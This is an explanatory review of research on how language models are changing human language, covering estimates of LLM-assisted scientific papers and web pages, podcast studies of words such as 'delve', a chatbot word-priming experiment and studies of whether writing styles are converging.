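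Holzwarth and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated collections of 100,000 texts in which they had set the share of AI-assisted texts, and each time it recovered that share to within two percentage points. This checks the arithmetic, but the simulation gave the procedure a direct sample of unassisted writing. For real papers, the researchers have to extrapolate q from 2018 to 2022, and small errors in q change the estimate a great deal. In 2022, 83% of papers contained at least one word from the list they used to compare countries, and in 2025, 95% did, which gave an estimate of 68%. If 90% of papers would have contained one in 2025 without AI, the same formula would give 50%.

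The formula also treats all authors as alike, though those who used a model may have seldom used the marker words before. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained a word from the list, compared with 79% of papers from elsewhere. Estimated model use in 2025 was 37% in the first group and 72% in the second. The average of these two estimates, weighted by number of papers, is about 61%, but applying the formula to all papers together gave 68%. Too few papers lacked a recorded country to explain the difference. Pooling different kinds of authors therefore seems to raise the estimate, and the 89% may be somewhat too high for the same reason.

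On the other hand, authors who delete the well-known words lower the estimate. Surveys also suggest that it is roughly right. Holzwarth and colleagues cite a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, in which more than 70% of respondents said they used models for help with writing. The researchers' own estimate for full papers across 2025 was 77%.

### Other fields and another language

Sanger and Maurer (2026), in *Have Large Language Models "Enhanced" the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?*, applied the excess-vocabulary method to 149,452 abstracts published by the American Society of Civil Engineers since 2000. The estimated share of abstracts carrying the style rose from 15.3% in 2024 to 26.9% in 2025. They chose the marker words by comparing usage with a long-term trend but measured the final gap against 2022, so the estimate includes any growth that would have happened anyway.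 "Underscore" was about 2,600% above its trend in 2025, while "sustainable", which followed a real shift in the field's interests, was never more than 96% above its trend in any year.

Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, searched the full text of articles from all disciplines in Dimensions, a large database of papers. Gray projected each word's use in 2023 and 2024 by assuming that it grew at the fastest yearly rate it had reached between 2016 and 2022. "Additionally" had never grown by more than 9% in a year, but it grew by 20% in 2023 and by 39% in 2024. In 2024, about 730,000 more articles than projected, or 12.2% of that year's total, contained at least two of eight words that strongly mark LLM-assisted text.

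Ahron Lee extended the method to Korean in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, using 398,296 abstracts from 2018 to August 2026. The Korean abstracts showed nothing unusual in 2023. The rise began in late 2024, about a year after the excess appeared in the English abstracts of the same articles. By 2026, a verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of Korean abstracts, compared with an expected 5.3%, while a plain verb meaning "look into" had fallen to a quarter of the frequency its trend predicted.

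Lee also corrected a flaw in the original method, which chose the words with the largest gaps and measured the gap on the same papers, and so partly selected words that rose by chance. Lee chose the words in one half of the journals, measured them in the other, and still found a gap of 33.0 points in 2026. Holzwarth and colleagues' formula gave 72.1% for the same papers. Much of the spread in the table below also comes from differences in method, so comparisons down a column are weak evidence of which field uses models most.

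| Texts | Source | Type of figure | 2024 | 2025 | Latest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical abstracts | Kobak and colleagues | lower bound | 13.5% | – | – |
| Biomedical abstracts, open access | Holzwarth and colleagues | estimate | 31% | 53% | 68% (December 2025) |
| Biomedical full papers, open access | Holzwarth and colleagues | estimate | 52% | 77% | 89% (December 2025) |
| Articles in all fields, full text | Gray | surplus over projected growth | 12.2% | – | – |
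| Computer science papers | Liang and colleagues | mixture estimate | up to 22% (to September) | – | – |
| Civil engineering abstracts | Sanger and Maurer | gap from 2022 | 15.3% | 26.9% | – |
| Korean abstracts | Lee | lower bound | 7.8% | 20.6% | 33.0% (January–August 2026) |

### Whether word counts can measure prevalence at all

According to Lee's summary, Topaz and Bahl argue that a shift in vocabulary is not a calibrated measure of how common AI-assisted writing is. Calibrating it would require a collection of recent papers in which the true share of AI-assisted texts is known. Nobody has one, so researchers can't check whether a gap of 13.5 points corresponds to a prevalence of 14%, 30% or 60%. Topaz and Bahl also object to using such estimates to explain who uses models, for example by country or field.

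Researchers have tested the method on years before ChatGPT, when the correct answer is zero. Kobak and colleagues ran their analysis on every year from 2013 to 2023. "Ebola" was 9.9 times as frequent as expected in 2015 and "zika" 40.4 times in 2017, but from 2013 to 2019 no word had a gap of more than one percentage point between its actual and expected frequency. The pandemic produced gaps of up to six points, all for words about its subject matter. For groups of words in the earlier years, Lee found false gaps of between −0.8 and 2.9 points, far below the 33.0 points of 2026. These tests are useful partly because they can expose errors. On Lee's first attempt, one pre-ChatGPT year showed a 33-fold excess of phrases such as "conclusion and suggestions", because some journals had started to print section labels inside their abstracts. Lee removed the labels from every year and ran the analysis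 again.

Gray also tested whether the increase could come from Dimensions having greater coverage of full texts for recent years, which would make every word seem to spread. Gray searched for "red", "blue" and "yellow", which models have no obvious reason to favour or avoid. Articles with at least one of these words exceeded the projection by 0.6% of the year's output, and articles with at least two fell slightly short of it. Greater coverage therefore does not explain the 12.2% surplus for the marker words.

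Tests of this kind show that ordinary drift in language is too small to explain the gaps, but Topaz and Bahl are right that the tests can't measure prevalence. Lee tried to calibrate the Korean figures with 1,437 abstracts that models wrote under known instructions, and the estimates depended heavily on those instructions. If authors typically had a model draft the abstract from a title, the word counts of 2026 implied a prevalence of 77% to 97%, with a margin of error from 58% to more than 100%. If authors had a model rewrite their own drafts, the counts of the two most telling words implied 66% to 90%. Light polishing by a model could not have produced the observed vocabulary even if every author had used it.

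Changes in subject matter are harder to rule out. When Lee kept only the words that three language models independently classed as style, the gap shrank from 33.0 points to 14.7. But when Lee matched each 2026 abstract with the most similar pre-ChatGPT abstract from the same journal, the gap was 34.1 points, about the same as the original.

Lee concludes that the gap is a lower bound only if writing done without models has kept to its old trend, and that word counts alone cannot show whether it has. Still, a 33-point gap is hard to explain without widespread use of models. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 85% of South Korean papers in 2025 and 28% of British ones, and a difference that large probably reflects some difference in use. But British authors already used many of the marker words before ChatGPT and may also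 be quicker to remove them, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Why "delve" declined while other words rose

The best-known marker words became less reliable once they were famous. Several studies of model vocabulary appeared in March and April 2024 and drew wide discussion. Geng and Trotta, whose follow-up study Gray describes, found that from about that time the frequency of "delve" and other publicised words in new preprints suddenly began to fall. Less publicised words that models favour, such as "significant", "additionally" and "crucial", kept rising. If scientists had simply stopped using models, both kinds of word should have fallen.

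Gray's explanation is that authors learned which words revealed their use of AI and stopped using them. An author can easily delete "delve" from a draft or tell the chatbot to avoid it, but few would think to delete "significant". The timing supports this explanation, since the change began just as the studies came out.

Newer models use "delve" less than older ones, which probably explains part of the later decline. The Korean abstracts show a similar turnover among words that had received much less publicity. A verb meaning "contribute" rose to 11.9% of abstracts in 2025 and fell to 7.8% in 2026, while an adjective meaning "mere" reached 11 times its expected frequency. Lee found that a Korean model from late 2024 used the words that had peaked that year, as one would expect if each generation of models brings its own vocabulary.

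This turnover in words makes a fixed list less useful every year. Holzwarth and colleagues studied papers from 2025 using words that had stood out in 2024, so their count misses any that began to stand out later. To deal with this problem, Gray left out words that had already declined, and also suggests looking at words that models use less than people do. An author can easily search a draft for "delve", but it is much harder to notice that an ordinary word is missing and put it back naturally.

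### The web

Academic papers are easy to compare over time because they have publication dates, a stable format and abstracts of similar length. Web pages lack these advantages, so Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) combined word counts with an AI detector in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study. They used Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month, and drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots between January 2021 and July 2026, 490,000 in all (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*). Pages behind a paywall or login are probably under-represented.

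Bestvater and colleagues ran the pages through Open Pangram, a freely available detector from the company behind Pangram. It flagged 10% of the pages from July 2026 as written or substantially edited by AI. Many pages in any snapshot are older than ChatGPT, and among pages published after its release, the detector flagged more than a third. It also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, before the public had ChatGPT. If that error rate has held, false alarms account for about one percentage point of the 10%. In early 2026, it flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, which suggests that universities and government agencies publish much less AI-written text or edit it more heavily.

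The researchers also counted four features in pages published after ChatGPT's release. The figures are uses per 10,000 words, averaged over six months:

| Feature | From January 2023 | From July 2024 | From January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas (before the last item in a list) | 34.0 | 44.1 | 55.5 |
| 27 words and phrases such as "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry" | 11.9 | 23.6 | 26.0 |
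| "Not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The features rose at different times. The vocabulary had already doubled by the start of 2024, and it peaked at 28.2 in the second half of 2025 before falling slightly. Em dashes became less common at first and rose only from 2025 on. "Not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled but still appears only about once every 4,000 words. The starting values are the least certain, because few pages in the early 2023 snapshots can have been published after November 2022, and very new pages may differ from the rest of the web.

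Em dashes may well become rarer again, because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 use far fewer of them than human writers do. Em dash counts could therefore fall in 2027 even while models write more of the web. Detectors have a similar weakness, since developers have to retrain them on the style of each new model.

### News in 34 languages

The same words have also spread in journalism, but less than in science. Juzek took the 20 words that GPT-4.1-mini overused most in each of 34 languages and compared their frequency in news from 2020 and 2021 with news from 2023 and 2024. The words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8, rising 15.1% on average across all 34. For comparison, 20 words per language that the model used about as often as people did fell by 4.5% on average. The overused words rose most in Romanian (88.9%), German (70.8%) and Czech (49.7%).

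The differences were statistically significant in every language, but Juzek sampled 298 million lines of text, and almost any difference is significant in a sample that large. The comparison words are better evidence because they let us compare the overused words with ordinary vocabulary in the same newspapers. In 28 of the 34 languages, the overused words became more common relative to the comparison words. Juzek also had data back to 2012 for ten languages, and in those the changes after 2022 were larger than in earlier periods.

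Korean was among the languages in which the overused words became less common. Juzek suspects that the mix of Korean news sources in the collection changed. The period studied may also have ended too early, since Lee found almost no change in Korean abstracts before late 2024.

Unlike the estimates for academic papers, a 15% rise in word frequency doesn't show what share of articles a model helped to write. Juzek's collection consists of single sentences in shuffled order, so it contains no whole articles to count. It also can't be used to distinguish a journalist who pasted in a chatbot's sentence from one who has started to write "emphasise" more often unaided.

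## Whether people adopt the words in their own speech

A word typical of chatbots can get into a person's writing in three ways. The person can paste in a passage that a chatbot wrote, have a chatbot edit their own passage, or choose the word themselves because they have come across it so often that it comes to mind. Only the third is uptake, a change in the person's own language. Someone who pastes "delve" into an abstract may never say it aloud, and will stop publishing it as soon as it stops appearing in the chatbot's output.

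Word counts in papers, web pages and news don't show whether people have adopted a chatbot's words or pasted them in. Unscripted speech is a better test, because nobody can paste a word into an answer they make up on the spot. Scripted speech has the same problem as writing. The Reuters Institute gives the example of speeches in the UK Parliament that open with "I rise to speak". If a chatbot drafted such a speech, reading it aloud doesn't show that the member has adopted its words.

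### Podcasts before and after ChatGPT

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) draws on 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, most of them about science or technology and all popular in the United States. The researchers chose these subjects because the speakers have probably seen a lot of model-written text. They took equal numbers of episodes of each show from before and after 2022, excluding 2022 itself, and listened to a sample episode of each show to check that people were talking freely.

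The researchers looked for 34 words that earlier work had linked to chatbots. Fourteen never occurred, including the verb "underscore", which had risen steeply in academic papers. Of the other 20 words, 14 became more common and 6 became less common. The table gives the seven statistically significant changes, and "delve" for comparison.

| Word | Uses per million words before 2022 | Uses per million words after 2022 | Change |
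| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| surpass | 1.47 | 3.53 | +141% |
| boast | 0.82 | 1.98 | +140% |
| strategically | 1.74 | 3.27 | +88% |
| delve (not significant) | 2.93 | 4.30 | +47% |
| align | 18.77 | 25.64 | +37% |
| significant | 39.74 | 46.63 | +17% |
| realm | 22.25 | 18.33 | −18% |
| crucial | 19.05 | 14.37 | −25% |

Anderson and colleagues also counted 87 synonyms of the chatbot words, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve". About half rose and half fell, and their average rise of about 3% could be chance. The chatbot words rose by about 23% on the same measure, which gives a rare word nearly as much weight as a common one. Total uses of the 20 chatbot words rose by only 4%, from about 214 per million to 223, and without "align" and "significant" the total would have fallen. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose partly because people now talk about aligning AI with human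 values, so its rise may reflect a new subject more than a change in style.

Lex Fridman's podcast also supplies more of the words in the later sample (31%) than in the earlier one (21%). The numbers of episodes match, but the show's later episodes are much longer. The show often discusses AI, and its guests may always have talked differently from guests on the other shows.

Anderson and colleagues caution that many of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. The words may have been spreading as "touch base" and "awesome" did in the 2000s, and models may only have sped this up. The researchers have no way of knowing how people would have talked if ChatGPT had never existed.

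### Estimating speech without ChatGPT

The synthetic control method is meant to supply that missing comparison. Economists use it to study one-time events, such as a new law in a single state. They combine data from other states in proportions that reproduce the first state's past, then use this mix to estimate what would have happened there without the law. Researchers can use the same method to study changes in word use.

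In an invented example, researchers want to know whether an event made a word more common. They find two other words, called donors, that the event should not have affected. For each word, they count how many episodes in every 1,000 contain it.

| | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | One year after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word under study | 10 | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| Donor A | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
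| Donor B | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
| Half A plus half B | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

Neither donor resembles the word under study, but an equal mix of the two exactly matches its values before the event. After the event the mix reaches 16, which is the estimate of what the word would have reached otherwise. The word reaches 24, 50% above that estimate. In a plain before-and-after comparison, the estimated effect would have been the whole rise from 14 to 24.

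Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) applied the method to speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, which they revised with a larger collection in July 2026. They gathered 1.4 million English podcast episodes published between January 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns during the middle ten minutes, and then filtered for spontaneous speech. Three people rated 399 episodes by listening for "um", repetitions and self-corrections, which are rare when someone reads from a script. A classifier trained on those ratings, about 90% accurate, scored the rest. The two filters left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours.

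To find out which words ChatGPT favours, the researchers had early GPT models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT's release, then compared the word counts before and after. "Delve" ranked first. They also checked meanings, so that mentions of Taylor Swift would not count as uses of the word "swift".

The control for "delve" is a mixture of 11 words, mainly "arc" (24%), "dose" (20%), "convey" (16%), "trauma" (12%) and "Mars" (11%). These words don't need to be similar in meaning. Yakura and colleagues wanted words whose use had followed the same path as that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release, and that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve" because ChatGPT might also affect how often people use those words. If it leads people to say "delve" where they used to say "explore", then "explore" falls because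 of ChatGPT, and a control that contained it would exaggerate the effect. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation*, written about an earlier version of the paper, describes the controls as mixtures of such synonyms.

### "Delve" in podcasts

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology episodes than its control predicted, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The researchers then ran a placebo test. They treated each of the 100 candidate donor words as if it were the word under study, built a control for it, and compared how badly the control fitted after the release with how well it had fitted before. If r of the n placebo words depart from their controls at least as much as "delve" does, then

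p = (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

None of the 100 placebo words departed as much as "delve", so its p-value was 1/101, or about 0.010, the lowest the test can give.

Other kinds of podcast show less. Figures in brackets are p-values.

| Podcasts | "Delve" against its control, December 2023 to May 2024 | November 2025 to April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Science and technology | +44% (0.010) | −15% (0.25) |
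| Education | +32% (0.059) | −11% (0.49) |
| Business | +31% (0.040) | −30% (0.069) |
| Sample from all categories | +9% (0.22) | −35% (0.050) |
| Sports | −7% (0.66) | −38% (0.21) |

The rise is clear in science and technology, likely in education and business, and indistinguishable from chance in the general sample. We would expect roughly this pattern if the word spread from people who read and write a lot of AI-assisted text. It also means the evidence concerns a particular group of speakers, who chose to appear on podcasts.

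The donor word "dose" is a possible weakness. People probably said it more often during the vaccination campaigns of 2021 and less often afterwards, which would lower the control and make the rise in "delve" look larger. When Yakura and colleagues chose the donor pool only by past frequency, p rose to 0.050, and when they used a simpler way of weighting the donors, it was 0.040. The result holds up, though less strongly than the headline figure suggests. Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most left the rise unchanged, so it doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts.

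The researchers repeated the analysis on 360,445 academic talks from the YouTube channels of research institutions, and "delve" again had p = 0.010. "Comprehend", "boast", "swift" and "meticulous" also rose. The talks are weaker evidence that people have adopted the words, because speakers often script them and a chatbot may have helped, but they do show that the podcast result is not limited to one collection. The researchers transcribed both collections with one fixed program because YouTube's transcripts had a sudden jump in "um" from May 2020, probably due to a software change.

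### Other words, and the fall of "delve"

A single famous word could become more common for many reasons, so the result across many words matters more. Yakura and colleagues ranked 3,535 words by how strongly the GPT models favoured them. In science and technology podcasts, the use of 28 of the top 36 words accelerated after ChatGPT's release relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly, while the use of the other 8 slowed, 2 of them clearly. The pattern weakened steadily further down the ranking and held without "delve". Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech.

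Use of the top 36 words sped up by an average of 0.030 base-10 logarithms per year, or about 7% a year, which adds up to roughly 11% by the end of the 18 months. Yakura and colleagues also report that the typical word in this group peaked about 50% above its control, but a curve's peak is always higher than its average.

They also pretended that ChatGPT had come out in each of 28 earlier months and measured the change in the top words over the following 18 months. The average change was close to zero (+0.0004), and a change appeared only when the 18-month window reached the real release. This is good evidence that the change did not come from a slow trend that had been running for years.

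Yakura and colleagues' list of words doesn't match Anderson and colleagues' very well. Use of "crucial" and "groundbreaking" clearly accelerated in Yakura's podcasts, but in Anderson's sample "crucial" fell by 25% and "groundbreaking" by 41%. The results for "crucial" can both be true if the word was already declining and then declined more slowly. Yakura and colleagues measure changes in how fast a word's use is rising or falling, while Anderson and colleagues measure changes in how often it is used. "Groundbreaking" occurred only about 34 times in Anderson's earlier sample and 22 times in the later one, so its fall may be due to chance. Results for individual words are unreliable in both studies, and the averages over many words deserve more trust.

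Use of "delve" peaked around the middle of 2024 and had dropped below its control by late 2025. Newer OpenAI models also add the word less often when they polish scientific abstracts. GPT-3.5 raised the odds of finding "delve" in an abstract about 380-fold and GPT-4o raised them 40-fold, while GPT-5 lowered them slightly. The public had also learned to associate the word with chatbots, and Yakura and colleagues think that some speakers now avoid it. In *Machine Speech, Human Speech*, Mezeklieva (2026) studies how people change their language to make it less like a model's.

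Avoidance can't easily explain the whole fall, because "delve" dropped furthest in the general sample (35%) and in sports (38%), where it had never clearly risen. Perhaps people who had never overused the word dropped it anyway because of its reputation, or the control may have become unreliable more than three years after the period it was fitted to. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed above their controls in science and technology podcasts, which fits better with people having adopted them.

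### An experiment with cups and mugs

Podcasts can show that words spread, but not that talking to a chatbot is enough to make someone adopt one. Yakura and colleagues tested this with 496 people, after publishing their analysis plan. Each participant played 12 rounds of a guessing game with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. In each round, the chatbot described one of six pictures, and the participant picked it out and then described the same picture aloud.

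The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two everyday synonyms to use for each of nine things. With some participants, for example, it used only "mug", "to repair" and "multicolored", and with others only "cup", "to fix" and "colorful". The words were assigned at random, so any difference between the groups must come from the chatbot. During the game, participants used a word in 61% of cases when the chatbot had used it and in 17% when the chatbot had used its synonym.

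Participants then spent three minutes on arithmetic and visual puzzles, and afterwards described new pictures aloud, without the chatbot, for an imagined future player. They still used the chatbot's words far more often than the alternatives, 58% against 23%. Finally, when shown a picture with both words and asked which they preferred, they picked the chatbot's word 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

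This is solid evidence that people copy a chatbot's words without noticing and keep using them for a few minutes after the conversation ends. The effect is about as large as in studies of conversations between people. The experiment provides little evidence about whether the effect lasts for months or years. Participants already knew all the words, and the chatbot used each one four times and never used the alternative, which is more concentrated exposure than anyone gets to "delve". Participants also had a reason to reuse words that had worked, since they thought they were describing pictures to another player. The effect was smaller in the final task, when they saw both words side by side, which suggests that the chatbot's influence weakens when people stop to choose.

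### A project that found no convergence

Two Harvard students, Ori Shemer and Zak Vaneck, looked for the same influence in writing. Their project, *Words Apart*, compared ten years of human writing online with ChatGPT's answers. According to Avi Blizovsky's article *People Aren't Starting to Write Like ChatGPT* (2026), on the Israeli science site Hayadan, they saw no sign that human writing was moving closer to ChatGPT's, although 88% of respondents to a survey they ran beforehand had expected the two to be growing more alike. ChatGPT used about three times as many words of empathy as people did, and talked less about itself and its experiences.

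The students first had to separate style from subject matter. People on Reddit explain how an engine works, while people ask ChatGPT for help with a CV, so the texts would differ even if their style were the same. Models also write some of the text on Reddit. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) investigated how much of the text in posts and comments from 51 popular Reddit communities was written by models between 2022 and 2024. But pasted text would make human writing look more like ChatGPT's, so it can't explain why the students found no convergence.

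The Harvard and podcast results can both be right, because they measure different things. The Harvard project tests whether people's writing as a whole is becoming more like a chatbot's, while the podcast studies track a few dozen words that chatbots are known to favour. In Anderson's sample, those words together gained about nine uses per million words, far too small a change to show up in a general comparison of style. A person can pick up "boast" from a chatbot without becoming more empathetic or less inclined to talk about themselves. The Harvard result is evidence against a broad shift toward ChatGPT's style, at least among people who write on sites like Reddit, and it fits the weak effect in Yakura's general sample.

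Small changes in vocabulary may be the easiest of AI's influences to detect and the least important. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago who took no part in the podcast research, told Scientific American that counting words is the right method for now, but that researchers may have to study sentence structure and how ideas are presented as models mature.

### What else could explain the rise

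Anderson and colleagues take existing trends most seriously as an explanation, and Yakura's method deals with much of this concern. Its control matches six years of a word's past, so it already includes any steady rise. Tests with 28 pretend release dates also found no speed-up before ChatGPT. Neither test can rule out some other change that began around the end of 2022 and affected the same words. If models amplified words that were already spreading, that would still count as uptake, although the models would not be the original source.

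Scripted speech is harder to rule out. Yakura's classifier uses only the middle of an episode, but the word count covers the whole recording, and a single use is enough for the episode to count. Hosts often read out sponsors' messages and introductions, where a phrase like "today we delve into" is likely to appear. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove such passages either. In their earlier sample, "delve" came up about 31 times in some 660 episodes, so at most one episode in 21 contained it. If Yakura's podcasts are similar, a 44% rise amounts to about two more episodes in every hundred, and hosts who had a chatbot write their introductions could account for that. This would also fit the later fall, because a word disappears from chatbot-written scripts as soon as the model stops using it, while people's habits change slowly. It is harder to explain this way why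 some words stayed above their controls after the models stopped favoring them.

Speakers may also have picked the words up from something they read. A scientist on a podcast may have met "delve" in a colleague's paper rather than a chatbot's reply. Bestvater and colleagues found that a detector flagged 10% of web pages in July 2026, so anyone who reads online meets model-written prose. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California argues that people who don't use chatbots pick up the style indirectly. This counts as uptake only if speakers have made the word their own, and not if they are quoting or paraphrasing the text in front of them. Yakura and colleagues simulated 2,000 speakers who copy their neighbours, with a chatbot talking to a few of them, and the chatbot's word spread to speakers who had no contact with it.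 The simulation shows how indirect spread could work, but not that it does, because the researchers built the speakers to copy each other.

Finally, some of the rise may come from people talking about the words themselves. The 44% figure covers December 2023 to May 2024, and studies of "delve" drew wide attention in March and April 2024. A technology podcast that makes fun of "delve" as ChatGPT's favourite word adds to the count. This could inflate the figure for "delve", but "boast" and "alongside" also rose, and hardly anyone was discussing them.

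Anderson and colleagues think only a long-term study of the same speakers could establish the cause. Researchers would have to record how much model-written language each person encounters, whether they use chatbots, and how their choice of words changes over the years.

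## Whether writing becomes more alike, and what is lost

People can pick up a chatbot's words without their writing becoming more alike. Homogenisation means that texts or writers differ less from one another, and researchers usually measure those differences by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In an invented example, five writers start using a chatbot that favours 24-word sentences. The table shows each writer's average sentence length before using the chatbot and in two possible outcomes afterwards.

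| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 20 | 32 |
| After, if everyone adds four words | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| After, if everyone moves halfway to 24 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 22 | 8 |

If everyone adds four words, the group's average changes but its members differ as much as before. Writers become more alike if each moves halfway to the chatbot's habit, even though the average changes less. Counts of words such as "delve" reflect only the average, so they don't show whether writers have become more alike.

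Variety within a text is separate from variety between texts. If every author adopts the same large vocabulary, each text uses a wider range of words, but the texts become more alike.

### Three collections before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies on seven datasets with more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. One part is observational and follows what people posted over the years. In the rest, the researchers had models rewrite human texts and compared the versions.

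The observational part covers 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum for creative writing, 379,583 articles from Patch, a network of local news sites in the United States, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science preprints. The researchers scored each text on five features. Four describe how varied its vocabulary is, and the fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated the variance between texts for each month, averaged it over the features, and fitted this model:

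variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × (0 before ChatGPT's release, 1 after) + b₃ × time since the release

b₁ is the trend before the release, b₂ is the jump at the release, and b₃ is the change in the trend afterwards, so the trend after the release is b₁ + b₃.

| Texts | Trend before | Jump at the release | Trend after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0022 |
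| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0023 |
| Patch articles | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0019 |

All three trends became more negative after the release, although the change for Patch is only just significant (p = 0.049). The abstracts had been growing more alike since at least 2018, and that trend became nearly three times as steep.

Sourati and colleagues also describe a sharp immediate drop, which appears only in Patch. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) repeats the finding but leaves out that limit. The drop is weak evidence about chatbots, because few local reporters could have changed how they wrote within weeks of the release.

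The researchers also tested whether the share of texts that a detector flagged as AI-written helped predict later variance, beyond what past variance predicted. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the test estimates about 40 coefficients from 62 months of data. Of the 83 months in the series, 59 came before ChatGPT, when nearly all of the detector's flags must have been false alarms. The observational data therefore show that variance fell, but don't establish why.

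### What rewriting does to the differences

The experiment is better evidence about the cause, because the original and revised texts differ only in the rewriting. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro revise them, using simple instructions such as "rephrase the text" or "correct its grammar".

They report that the variance of writing complexity fell by 21–50%. Because variance is based on squared distances from the average, a typical text moved 11–29% closer to the average. The variance fell in 11 of the 12 comparisons, which covered the two main instructions, three models and two collections. It rose only when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts, from 0.0090 to 0.0111.

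In practice, writers use different models and reject some changes, so the effect on published writing is probably smaller. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones write differently. The measure captures differences that a program can count, which may not be the ones that affect whether writers sound alike to a reader.

### Vocabulary has not shrunk

If models were flattening scientific English, we might expect its vocabulary to shrink. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, looked for this in preprint abstracts from 2010 to 2025, drawn from an archive of more than 2.7 million submissions. They used Heaps' law, which relates the number of different words V to the total number of words N:

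V = a × N^b

A higher b means that new words appear faster as the collection grows. ChatGPT's answers in an older dataset had a slightly lower b than human answers (0.522 against 0.539), so a lot of model text might be expected to lower it. In the abstracts, b and vocabulary size instead rose slightly faster after 2022. Bentley and colleagues conclude that models do not appear to have reduced lexical diversity so far. But the archive has also grown, and more papers on more subjects bring in more words regardless of style.

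The clearer change was in turnover, the share of the most common words that are new to the list each year. If three of this year's top 20 words were not in last year's top 20, turnover is 15%. Turnover rose sharply from 2023 on, though only two year-to-year comparisons fall in that period. It can be high even when writing is becoming more alike, for example if thousands of authors take up "crucial" in one year and drop it two years later.

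*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) offers the strongest evidence against homogenisation. It analyses the full text of 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on human–computer interaction. Vocabulary became more varied, even after allowing for paper length, and sentence rhythm stayed irregular. The amount of phrasing shared between papers, the most direct test of convergence, began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, and was back at its historical level in 2026. Chatbots were commonplace by then, so any convergence they had caused among CHI authors should have been visible.

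CHI papers did become harder to read, and their words got longer, but that shift too began before authors could have used chatbots. Kosch and colleagues think language models sped up a long drift toward denser prose. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found a similar change after 2022 in four collections of abstracts, with longer words, lower readability scores and less variation in how deeply sentences nest their clauses. The change was strongest in papers about AI.

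Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Word choice within civil engineering abstracts had been growing less varied for decades, and Sanger and Maurer suggest that models may be reversing that trend. Sourati and colleagues found that average complexity rose after ChatGPT's release while the variance between texts fell, so individual texts became richer as the collection became more uniform. The CHI result is harder to reconcile, and it may mean that full papers keep more of their authors' habits than short abstracts do.

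### Whose style the writing moves toward

When writing converges, some writers have to change their style more than others. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indian and 58 American participants to write four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, which they could accept or ignore.

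When writers used AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A classifier correctly identified the writer's country for 90.6% of unaided texts and 83.5% of texts written with suggestions. For the emails alone, which don't mention dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indian writers who used the suggestions moved 0.22 standard deviations toward the style of unaided Americans, while Americans who used them moved 0.12 toward the style of unaided Indians.

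The content changed too. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi, and for a festival it was always Christmas. Three Indian participants chose sushi with suggestions, and none did without them. An unaided essay on Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with suggestions focused on family gatherings and "joyous celebrations". Errors didn't fall more among the Indian participants than among the Americans, so fixing grammar can't explain the convergence.

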